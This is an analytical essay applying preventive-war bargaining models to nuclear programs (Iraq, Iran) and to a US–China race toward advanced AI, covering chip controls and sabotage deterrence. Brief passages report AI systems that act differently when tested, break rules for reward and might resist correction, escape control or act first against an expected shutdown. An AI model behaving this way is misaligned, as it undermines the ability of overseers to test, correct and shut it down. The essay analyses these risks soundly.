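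In Bas and Coe's model an attack always ends the program, so D loses nothing by waiting until the weapon is close. A real government's strikes may become less effective as a program spreads to more sites, which gives it a reason to attack even if the weapon is still years away.

### Measuring what leaders expected

Leaders start preventive wars because they expect power to shift against them, and a successful war stops the shift. Data on how power actually shifted are therefore a poor guide to what leaders feared. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson built a statistical model to forecast states' future power and used the forecasts to stand in for leaders' expectations. When a state's forecast chance of winning a future war rose, other states became more likely to start a war against it.

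This is the most direct evidence for the basic condition because it concerns wars in general, not just the few attacks on nuclear programs. Bas and Schub later found that the effect shrinks when the shift is harder to predict, which also supports the condition.

But a forecast based on a state's known capabilities only roughly measures what its rivals' leaders believed. It also can't include secret weapons programs, which Debs and Monteiro argue are the dangerous kind. The result doesn't identify the mechanism either. A state that expects to grow stronger may make bolder demands before it does, and its rivals may be fighting over those demands.

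### Why lopsided pairs are more dangerous

In the basic condition, the smallest fall in D's chance of winning that triggers a war depends only a little on D's initial strength. With the running example's costs, this threshold is about 0.08 if D starts with a 0.9 chance of winning and about 0.12 if the two states start evenly matched.

Schub (2017) argues in *Unfair fights* that D's initial strength should matter much more than this. Fighting a weak state costs less than fighting a strong one and the outcome is more certain, so a risk-averse leader needs less provocation to attack a weak state than an equal. If war against an equal cost D 0.25 per period instead of 0.05, the smallest fall that would trigger war would be 0.34. The example's fall of 0.35 would then barely be enough, whereas a dominant D with low costs would attack to stop a fall less than a quarter as large.

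Schub's *Unfair Fights*, a poster on the same project, describes the test, which uses 113 observations of rivals with nuclear programs and 16 of large shifts in power between major states. It measures relative strength by military spending, on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance of preventive conflict is 16 percent for a pair like Egypt and Iraq between 1976 and 2002, where the declining state scored 0.44. It is 21 percentage points higher for a pair like the United States and Iraq between 1987 and 2000, where the declining state scored 0.98.

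Schub concludes that a rising state is most dangerous to peace when it is weak and seeks a powerful weapon, and that a state catching up with an equal is less dangerous. The poster counts this as good news for the United States and China. But the evidence comes almost entirely from nuclear programs, and the 16 shifts between major states are too few to settle the question.

Schub also warns in the poster that shifts in power don't happen at random. A weak state may want a nuclear weapon because it faces a much stronger enemy, which would make lopsided pairs common in the data for reasons unrelated to bargaining. Military spending may also measure the ability to carry out an attack. Fuhrmann gives the example of Zambia, which had reason to fear a South African bomb in the 1970s but could hardly have destroyed the program by itself.

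### Programs that never started

All of these tests start from programs that exist or from power that visibly grows. In Debs and Monteiro's model, R will not start a program if D can detect it reliably enough. A researcher who collected cases of nuclear programs would therefore miss every pair of states in which the threat of attack kept R from starting one.

The data therefore contain mostly states that expected to escape attack or thought the weapon was worth the danger. Low attack rates among them don't show whether threats deter. Any states that threats deterred from starting a program would be missing from the data, but most states without a program never wanted one. To separate these two groups, researchers would need to know why particular governments decided against a bomb, and governments rarely record that fear was the reason. Bas and Coe's test of nonproliferation deals has a similar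 gap, because there are few records of offers that a government considered but never made.

The same secrecy limits the evidence on known cases. Apart from American estimates, Bas and Coe had no direct evidence of how far along potential attackers thought a program was. They assume that allies such as Israel and South Korea often had the same information as the United States, but allies can interpret the same information differently.

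### What Iraq did after Osirak

Individual cases show what happened after a strike, though they can't supply the missing numbers. The models' predictions about delay depend on how R responds to being slowed and whether D then has a reason to attack again.

France supplied the Osirak reactor to Iraq for peaceful purposes, and the IAEA had it under safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to reveal any military use. As early as 1977, Israel had proposed to Iran that they jointly strike Iraq's nuclear sites. In September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, Iranian jets attacked the reactor and did little damage. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

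Iraq had no nuclear weapon ten years after the strike, so the strike may have caused a long delay. But according to Bas and Coe, Iraq was seeking bomb material only through a reactor before 1981, and by 1991 it was also enriching uranium. Some of its facilities survived the Gulf War partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. As in the earlier example of a bombed program, the strike raised the cost of a program but lowered the chance of detecting it, and Iraq did not give up trying to build a bomb.

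Historians disagree about what the strike achieved. In a 2011 article that Bas and Coe use for the program's early years, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that Iraq had no real weapons program before the attack and started a secret one because of it. Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* cites other skeptics, including Dan Reiter, who put "success" in quotation marks in the title of a 2005 article about the strike, and Richard Betts, who wrote "The Osirak Fallacy". Defenders of the strike can answer that a reactor under inspection might still have given Iraq plutonium sooner than enrichment would have given it weapons-grade uranium. Neither side can test what would have happened without the attack.

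Bas and Coe assume in their coding that Iraq would have got the bomb if the Gulf War had not intervened, which implies that Israel's 1981 strike only delayed it. If so, the strike kept Iraq from a bomb only because Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990, which Israel could not have foreseen.

The model also fits the years between 1981 and the Gulf War badly. In the model, D should become more suspicious with every period of silence and eventually attack, but Fuhrmann's survey lists no attack on Iraq's program in those years, even though the program was growing in secret. D also knows that R is always trying to build a weapon, but a real government may believe after a successful strike that it has solved the problem, and take silence as confirmation.

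### Iran before the strikes

Iran's program was much further along. By late 2024, according to USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* (2024), Iran could have enriched enough uranium for one weapon in two weeks or less. Building a warhead and fitting it to a missile would probably have taken from several months to more than a year. In terms of Bas and Coe's model, Iran had finished the first stage.

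Iran's behavior contradicts one of the model's results. In the model, R always keeps working on a weapon when there is no deal. Iran was able to build one, but US intelligence agencies judged in their annual threat assessment of March 2025 that it was not doing so, and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the country's earlier weapons program. The threat of attack may have held Iran back, as in Debs and Monteiro's model, or Iran may have valued the ability to build a weapon as leverage in negotiations, as in Spaniel's.

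Bas and Coe's rule for coding estimates also fails to explain why the attack on Iran came in June 2025 rather than a year or two earlier. Iran was within four years of a weapon throughout 2024 and 2025, so a test like theirs would have placed it in the more dangerous group all along.

That month, before the strikes, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the agency's board that Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium was growing and that questions about its program remained open. He said the agency could not provide assurance that the program was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped answer them (UN News, 2025).

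### From a twelve-day campaign to a longer war

Reuters reported that the Israeli and American strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but its uranium may have survived. The last IAEA estimate of Iran's stock, from June 13, 2025, was 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further to weapons grade. In November 2025, according to PBS, the agency said it had "lost continuity of knowledge" about Iran's declared material at the damaged sites.

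Diplomacy then weakened the agency's position. Iran had agreed on a process for resuming safeguards at the bombed sites. In November 2025, the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium, and Iran responded by canceling the agreement (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, eight months after the first strikes.

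The stated aim of the Iran war was to prevent Iran from building an atomic bomb, according to the Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026), which draws on Reuters. After three months of war, the agency's assessment had hardly changed, and it was still asking Iran what had happened to the uranium. By August, Washington was moving from sustained military pressure to an effort to choke Iran's economy, according to Ben Ari's *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026).

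By mid-November inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant* quoted the agency as saying it did not know the exact location of the Isfahan enrichment plant, or whether the plant held nuclear material. Iran had declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that the strikes hit later that month.

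### Why the second war came so soon

The first strikes may only have postponed the problem. If D delays a jump in R's power without making it less likely to come, it has the same reason to attack when the jump is near again. The delay may have been shorter for Iran than for Iraq, eight months compared with ten years, because Iran kept its knowledge of enrichment and perhaps its uranium, whereas Iraq had lost the centerpiece of its program. However, US intelligence put Iran's time to a weapon at up to a year both in the summer of 2025 and in the spring of 2026. If that estimate is right, Iran was not clearly closer to a bomb when the second war began than just after the first strikes.

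Another explanation is that D's suspicion can grow even when nothing happens. Suppose that after the June strikes D thought there was a 62 percent chance that Iran was still in the second stage. In the running example, D reaches that level after two silent periods and attacks after five, so it would wait for three more. Coe's periods last three months to a year, so the wait would be nine months to three years. The shortest wait roughly matches the actual gap, but only because the starting estimate and the length of a period were chosen to fit.

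On this reading, the strikes helped cause the next war by ending the inspections that could have reassured D. That depends on what inspectors would have found, whether Washington and Israel would have believed them, and whether Iran had a real alternative. In September, Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, gave the government's position that normal safeguards were "materially impracticable" under continuous attack. There is reason to take this seriously because, as Coe and Vaynman argue, inspections can also show an enemy what to bomb, but a government hiding uranium would say the same thing.

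A third reading emphasizes the cost of war. The June campaign was short, and it may have convinced leaders in both countries that they could fight Iran at low cost. This reading fits Schub's finding about lopsided pairs and doesn't require any change in Iran's program. It also suggests the war may have been a miscalculation. In the running example, D prefers attacking a known second-stage program at a cost of 0.05 per period and prefers tolerating it at 0.06. The war has drained US military stocks and disrupted the Strait of Hormuz, a danger Fuhrmann had already described as part of the American debate. Brent crude rose from about $72 a barrel in late February to about $96 in mid-November, according to CBS News' *U.N. agency pushes for access to key Iran nuclear site*.

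The nuclear program may also have been a smaller part of the motive than the official aim suggests. On November 12 President Trump said, "We don't need a deal with Iran", and described the end of the war as a question of when the United States wanted it. If the purpose was to stop a future Iranian bomb, ending the war without finding the uranium would not achieve it. Yet Scripps News' *US offers millions for information on Iran's nuclear program* (2026) reported that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about the program, which Trump had repeatedly claimed to have obliterated. At least some officials evidently still consider the problem unresolved.

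These readings can all be partly true, and the records that would show how much each one mattered are secret. Whether Iran can still reach its enriched uranium is easier to check, at least in principle. If it can reach most of it, two rounds of attacks have caused little delay. International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026) reported in November that Iran has ruled out sending the uranium abroad. A deal to do so would be the most direct way to keep a later government from using it.

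## Where contests over AI fit the models and where they do not

The effects of a finished nuclear weapon are well understood, so governments argue mainly about how close a program is and what an attack would achieve. In a contest over AI, they would also have to guess what the finished product could do. Writers who apply the models to AI usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed it. They usually treat the United States, whose companies lead in developing the most capable AI systems, as the rising state R and China as the declining state D.

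### How large would the shift be?

The case for expecting war extends Fearon's 1995 argument. If the first state to build superintelligence could disarm every rival, it might promise beforehand not to do so, but nobody could punish it afterwards for breaking the promise. D would therefore have to fight now or depend permanently on R's goodwill. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this undercuts the case for racing because, if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, a race to build it makes a great-power war more likely.

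In the bargaining models, R's aims never change. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a real government gets new leaders, and that leaders may want more as dominance comes within reach. D may therefore doubt R's restraint even if it trusts the people now in charge. Patell and Guest also think it far from clear that such dominance is possible.

Fearon, one of the skeptics, argues in an essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear rival would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost at once, in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. The rival could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks or smuggle warheads into the attacker's territory, and it wouldn't need AGI for any of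 this. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* similarly argues that a first strike that destroyed 95 percent of Russia's or China's arsenal would leave enough to do vast damage to the United States.

In the models' notation, these arguments are about cR rather than p'. Once R is strong, D can still count on a share of p' + cR, which can be large even if p' is small. Fearon's example is North Korea, whose economy is tiny next to America's. It would lose a war with the United States, so its p' is close to zero, but its weapons make cR high enough to protect it from invasion.

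Suppose that two nuclear-armed states are evenly matched, that war would lower each state's payoff by 0.3 per period, and that AGI would make R certain to win any war from the next period on.

| Outcome | Total value to D |
|---|---|
| War now | 2.0 |
| Peace, and R still fears nuclear retaliation | 3.7 |
| Peace, and R can now fight at no cost | 1.0 |

D attacks only if it thinks R has more than a 63 percent chance of escaping retaliation. With these illustrative numbers, AGI that transformed conventional warfare but left nuclear deterrence intact would not cause a war.

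Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. They suggest that asking whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair reply to anyone certain that deterrence will hold, but it doesn't support an estimate above 63 percent, so the argument depends on what leaders happen to believe.

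RAND exercises on how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI provide some evidence on how beliefs affect the choice (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have to bypass the government's usual processes. Participants also defined AGI differently, which affected how much time they thought they had. Karl Mueller's essay in the 2025 collection likewise treats leaders' beliefs about AGI as more important for stability than the technology itself.

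Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize territory that is not vital to a nuclear-armed rival, and that better targeting could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues point out that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would also make control of the island more valuable.

### How fast, and for how long?

Forecast dates for AGI have moved closer. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. By October 2026, according to Rendall and colleagues, many expected AGI within a decade, and a few thought it had already arrived. AI agents now play a crucial part in engineering new AI systems, which Rendall and colleagues see as arguably the start of a cycle in which AI speeds up its own improvement.

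Faster research does not necessarily shift military power equally fast. A design for a better drone swarm still has to go through factories, procurement and training, and Fearon's essay describes thousands of small decisions at each step. In 2025, Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he thought armies and economies would need more than a few years after its arrival to absorb it. The lag should be shortest for cyberattacks, which need no factories.

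The lag matters because D can tolerate a steady decline if it takes long enough, at least eleven periods in the running example. But extreme speed could also prevent a war. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* argues that if AGI improved itself so fast that no rival could keep up, the weaker state would have no feasible attack left. The bargaining models imply the same, because D needs at least one period in which it knows the shift is coming and can still strike. A shift is therefore dangerous when it is too fast for D to tolerate but still leaves it time to attack.

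Two essays in the 2025 collection disagree about speed for other reasons. Sarah Kreps, who has written with Fuhrmann about attacks on nuclear programs, fears a long period in which neither side knows how far the other has got, and thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks haste is the danger because it leads developers to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but competition gives both sides a reason to hide their progress.

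The nuclear models also assume that a shift in power is permanent, but a lead in AI might be temporary. Suppose that in the running example D catches up with R after a few periods. If R does not attack while it is ahead, D will accept a lead that lasts two periods but go to war to prevent one that lasts three.

It is unclear how long an American lead would last. According to Patell and Guest, a state with more capable AI could use it to build the next generation sooner, which could lengthen its lead. But Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Mueller suggests that China might even be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy them and try to put the technology to better use. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which fits that strategy, although a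 state racing in secret might look the same.

### What can a rival see?

The central question in Debs and Monteiro's model of hidden arming is whether the other side has a program. In the contest over AI, each side knows that the other has one but is uncertain how far it has got and what it is for. Governments can count missiles, but they have no comparable measure of AI. Rendall and colleagues describe existing assessments of AI capability as imprecise and often off target. Frontier systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them, and they sometimes behave differently as a result. Two states could therefore read the same evidence differently and both expect to win a war, which is Fearon's other explanation for why bargaining fails.

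Data centers are easier to find, but Brundage doubts that signals visible from outside could show whether a center is doing civilian or military work. He is more hopeful about accounting for the chips, because each can do only a limited number of computations per second and a few suppliers make the most advanced ones. Jane Vaynman, who wrote with Coe on why arms control is rare, and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. They put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because checking compliance with a treaty would expose military and economic secrets.

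Bas and Coe's model of an observed program seems a better match, but it assumes that both states learn at once when R finishes a weapon. A nuclear test provides such a moment, but AI has no equivalent. *towards mutually assured cooperation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people will probably recognize only in hindsight when AI became decisive.

In the running example, D attacks after five silent periods because by then it is 90 percent sure that R is in the second stage, a figure that depends on D knowing that R has not finished. If R could finish without anyone noticing, there would be a 20 percent chance after five silent periods that it already had, and attacking would be worth 5.0 to D, less than the 5.6 it could get by settling. A state that can't tell when it is too late to attack has a reason to attack earlier than the model predicts, or not to attack at all.

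R may not know its own AI capabilities either. A government that tests a bomb learns whether it works, but a company may need months to find out what a new model can do, and its government may learn even later.

### What would an attack cost, and how much time would it buy?

Most states whose nuclear programs were attacked did not yet have nuclear weapons. China and the United States both have them, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. They add, however, that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and that a government might take a similar risk if it had clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

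The example of two evenly matched nuclear powers gives a rough idea of how much the cost of war matters. If war cost each state 0.3 per period, D would not fight over AGI that left deterrence intact, but it would if the cost fell below about 0.21. Attacks short of war could have much lower costs. Mueller's list includes missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, some of which would take very little investment and might be hard to trace.

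How long an attack would delay a program depends on what it destroys. Chip factories and large data centers are expensive and slow to rebuild. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy to other sites before an attack, and the researchers' knowledge would also survive. In Debs and Monteiro's longer game, D never attacks if the attack would delay R by only one period. An attack on an AI program may be closer to that case than Israel's strike on Osirak was.

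Copying also gives D an alternative to war. A stolen bomb design is of little use without uranium or plutonium, but a state with enough computing power could run a stolen model. Mueller points out that if China expects to learn from American research through espionage, destroying that research would be counterproductive.

### Preventing a monopoly or keeping one

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, made the most direct attempt to apply the theory of preventive war to AI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, lists the four variables in their framework:

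- the characteristics of the expected shift in power
- the effectiveness of different ways of preventing it
- the cost of each
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including a conflict in which the rival makes excessive demands once it is strong.

The first three correspond to quantities in the bargaining models, but the fourth does not, because in those models a stronger R always demands more and D always knows it. Burdette and Demelash thus allow for a D that expects a large shift and does not fear it, as in Yoder's work on states with compatible aims.

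They argue that the pressure to attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and expect the first state's lead to last. They consider three scenarios for how this pressure could lead to war and conclude that the absolute probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the paper, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks rather than wars, which could include limited strikes.

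The basic war condition gives one reason to expect this ranking. Suppose two states are evenly matched, AGI raises the leader's chance of winning to 0.9, and the odds become even again once the follower catches up. Power shifts by 0.4 each time. Before the leader has AGI, the follower is the declining state, and it attacks if each side's losses from war would be less than about 0.16 per period. While only the leader has AGI, the leader is the declining state, and it attacks if these losses would be less than about 0.18. The leader accepts greater losses because it is more likely to win. If AGI also reduced the leader's losses, the difference would be larger. The leader also knows that it has AGI, whereas the follower would have to act on a forecast.

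If war would cost each side 0.17, only the leader would attack. But a follower that foresaw this would have good reason to strike first, because immediate war is worth 3.3 to it, while one more period of peace followed by the leader's attack is worth 0.37. So the ranking depends on the follower doubting that the leader would use its advantage to attack.

The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to attack the Soviet Union, which gives some grounds to doubt that a state leading in AI would attack its rivals. Winter-Levy and Lalwani attribute this restraint to ethical, political and normative constraints, and Spaniel puts more weight on exhaustion after the Second World War. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that a state with AGI could be strong enough to defeat all its rivals at once and might attack before they caught up. In the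 late 1940s, the United States had too few bombs to quickly defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union, so the precedent is weaker evidence if AGI proves as powerful as LawAI assumes.

### Two RAND models of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race itself. Two identical countries each choose once between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The country that does so first gains W, and the other gains L. If only one accelerates, the other still gets there first with probability e, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm K.

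Each country does best to accelerate, whatever the other does, if

**(0.5 − e)(W − L) > K.**

For example, let W = 10, L = 4 and e = 0.25, so that the left side is 1.5.

| | Payoff if K = 1 | Payoff if K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 7 | 7 |
| Accelerating alone | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Keeping to the baseline alone | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Both accelerate | 6 | 5 |

With K = 1 both countries accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. With K = 2 neither gains by accelerating alone, so restraint is stable once both have chosen it. But if one country expects the other to accelerate, it will accelerate too, because K is then unavoidable and caution only lowers its chance of winning. The K = 2 case is a coordination game, in which the main obstacle is a lack of assurance that the other side will hold back.

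Abraham and colleagues then let the race run over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and both countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress along the way. Suppose that K = 1, so that accelerating gains a country 0.5 if AGI arrives that round, and that it loses 0.05 in returns if AGI does not arrive. Restraint is then stable only while the chance of AGI is below about 9 percent per round. A threat to accelerate permanently if the other country does can also sustain restraint, but only while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. The model implies that cooperation becomes harder as AGI gets closer. It also assumes that the two countries agree on the gains and dangers, which they list among its limitations.

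Neither country can attack in this model, and K covers other dangers besides war between great powers. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds hostile action. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the highest growth but both countries choose sabotage. He then adds "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes, each of which makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when he includes risks that build up for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control over AI.

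The two RAND studies differ on repetition, which can help in the first but does harm in Root's. They agree that cooperation depends on shared danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows that shared danger may not be enough. In its model, a state deploys AGI if going first is better than going second, even if it expects to lose by going first. Danger restrains a state only if waiting would reduce that danger, so a state that expects its rival to deploy anyway has little reason to wait.

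### Private companies and civilian uses

The bargaining models treat R as a single decision-maker, but in the United States, companies are developing the most advanced AI. Patell and Guest think this matters less than it seems. The government can buy what companies make, and it has already awarded contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Rivals may also assume that companies and the government have close ties, whether or not they do. When AlphaGo, a program built by Google-owned DeepMind, surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American state power.

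But private development weakens deterrence. In Debs and Monteiro's game, the threat of attack works because whoever decides to start a program also suffers if D attacks. A company weighs the gains to its investors, while the harm from a war would fall on everyone. A deal is also harder if the government that signs it does not run the program. However, Mueller notes that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control and use AGI developed by a private laboratory. If so, they would expect a smaller shift in power and have less reason to attack.

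AI's civilian uses remove another restraint in the models, the cost of a program, because AI could bring in income even if it never has any military use. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that it could be worth between $17.1 trillion and $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. The cost m in Debs and Monteiro's condition, (1 − s)δΔ ≤ m, would then be negative, and R would go ahead however well D could monitor it. Asking a government to give up AI would be much like asking it to give up economic growth, which Chadefaux thought too valuable to trade away.

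D may also gain from R's progress. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the country that comes second still benefits from using AGI, so L is positive, whereas a country gets no similar benefit from a rival's bomb. RAND (2026) describes national competition in AI as five separate races, including those for AGI, for military advantage and for adoption throughout the economy. A country could lose the race for AGI but win the one for adoption, so D might become stronger relative to R even after R reached AGI.

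### Would the winner control what it had built?

A state that builds a bomb can normally expect to control whether it is used. Rendall and colleagues argue that this may not hold for superintelligence, which might pursue goals its developers did not intend and resist correction. They point to AI systems that already knowingly break rules to earn rewards in training, citing August 2026 reports on a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There is disagreement about how far such behavior predicts what a much more capable system would do.

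This possibility affects both states' choices. Suppose that in the running example the finished product has some chance of escaping control, which would leave both states with nothing.

| Chance of losing control | Highest chance per period of R's success that D tolerates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7% |
| 10% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 2.9% |

D becomes more willing to attack because it now fears both R's power and R's failure to control the system. R also has more reason to stop, but in this example it would stop on its own only if the chance of losing control were above about 80 percent. Without the program R expects only 0.09 per period, so it has little to lose. A state that already had a large share of the benefit would stop at a much lower risk.

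If both states believed the danger was that high, R would hold back for its own safety, and D would not need to enforce anything. A nuclear rival has no comparable reason to give up a weapon that works. But both states would have to agree about the danger, and experts disagree about it. In the 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A government that believed the other researchers, or that trusted its own engineers more than its rival's, would keep developing AI.

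Rendall and colleagues also suggest that AI could become a party to the conflict. If people feared that an AI was about to gain the upper hand, and the AI expected them to shut it down, each might have a reason to act first even though both preferred to cooperate. Fearon's two gunslingers are in the same position, but models of two states bargaining over a program have no third player to represent the AI.

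## Ways of slowing a rival's AI and what the models predict

The United States already limits China's access to advanced AI chips. Other proposals would have states threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, have the leading state promise not to abuse its lead, or have everyone slow down together. Writers on AI policy seldom estimate how much these measures would change the risk of war, so most of the figures here are inferred from the nuclear models using illustrative values.

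### Export controls on chips

Chhabra, who works on national security policy at the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap (Chhabra (2025)). In a paper sketching two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it gains if they fall behind. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, has argued the other side all year, and he also has a commercial interest.

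It is hard to tell how much the controls have slowed China, because nobody can observe how far it would have got with free access to chips. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* put China about six months behind, but the gap could be that size whether the controls had a large effect or a small one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals, and its developers partly credited better algorithms. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites this as evidence that chips are an unreliable guide to progress.

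The controls may matter more later. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that China might steal an American model and still lack the computing power to compete. The controls would then prolong an American lead even if the laboratories protected their secrets poorly.

Whether a longer lead is safer depends on which state's fears one considers. In the last section's example, two states are evenly matched, and AGI raises the leader's chance of winning to 0.9 until the follower catches up. Suppose war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. Once the leader has AGI, it is the declining state. If its chance of winning falls back to 0.5 in equal steps over six periods or fewer, it does better to attack. If the fall takes seven or more, it does better not to. Controls that slow China's rise could therefore remove an American motive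 for war.

The same delay means a longer period of weakness for the follower. The next table gives the highest cost of war at which the follower would still attack to stop the leader from getting AGI first. The table assumes the lead ends all at once and the leader does not attack while ahead.

| Length of the lead | Follower attacks if war costs each side less than |
|---|---|
| 1 period | never attacks |
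| 2 periods | 0.01 |
| 5 periods | 0.05 |
| 10 periods | 0.10 |
| 20 periods | 0.14 |
| Permanent | 0.16 |

Controls that lengthened the leader's lead from five periods to twenty would nearly triple the cost of war the follower would accept. If the follower expects the leader to attack during its lead, the follower gains nothing from the lead being short, because the outcome of the war would be permanent.

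Chip controls make the gap between leader and follower last longer, which calms the leader and alarms the follower. Burdette and Demelash think the leader is more likely to start a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than the follower is to attack, though they consider both unlikely. If they are right, the controls reduce the larger danger and increase the smaller one. That judgment could reverse if AI begins to speed up its own development, since a small initial chip shortage might then grow into a lasting gap.

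The controls might also only postpone China's rise. If China will have enough chips of its own by a foreseeable date, and will then catch up as fast as it would have without the controls, the leader can wait until just before that date and face the same choice. The models support controls that make China catch up gradually, but give much less support to controls that hold it back completely until they fail.

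### Threatening to sabotage a dangerous project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a major power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into permanent dominance. Because every major power could do this, they argue, none could safely make an aggressive bid for superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

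MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts to stop a rival's program before the rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program in their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. MAIM is therefore a case of what Schram calls hassling, and the models of hidden programs and limited strikes apply to it more directly than Cold War theory does.

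The 2025 strategy predicts that states will behave this way and recommends that they make the arrangement safer. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on stages of escalation, discuss which projects each side finds intolerable, be open about large projects, and show restraint in fortifying them.

Delaney breaks the forecast into three claims and gives a rough probability for each:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
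- If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

The combined probability of all the steps is about 25 percent. The individual estimates are one analyst's guesses, but they show why even someone who finds each step more likely than not should doubt the forecast, which requires every step to hold.

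#### What would the threat cost the leader?

In Debs and Monteiro's game, a state doesn't start a weapons program if its rival is likely enough to notice and destroy it. In the running example, where the program costs 0.1, the chance of being stopped has to be at least 68 percent to deter the state. If sabotage succeeds 80 percent of the time, the rival has to notice at least 85 percent of programs.

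That deterrent works because R loses the money it spent. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses its AI program whether it halts under threat or carries on and is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Their objection holds in the model if AI earns R 0.1 along the way instead of costing 0.1. R would then go ahead even if the rival stopped 68 percent of programs, unless each successful act of sabotage caused R about 0.3 in further losses beyond the program itself.

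Sabotage severe enough to make the threat work would have to reach well beyond one experimental project. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economic and military power, so that country may see an attack on it as more serious than the attacker intended. Such broad sabotage would therefore be more likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even if a rival races anyway. The rival would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and if it refused all talks while fortifying its sites, others would learn what it intended. This is a plausible way to gain time and information, but it is weaker than the claim that no state would dare to race.

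#### Can states see what they are supposed to stop?

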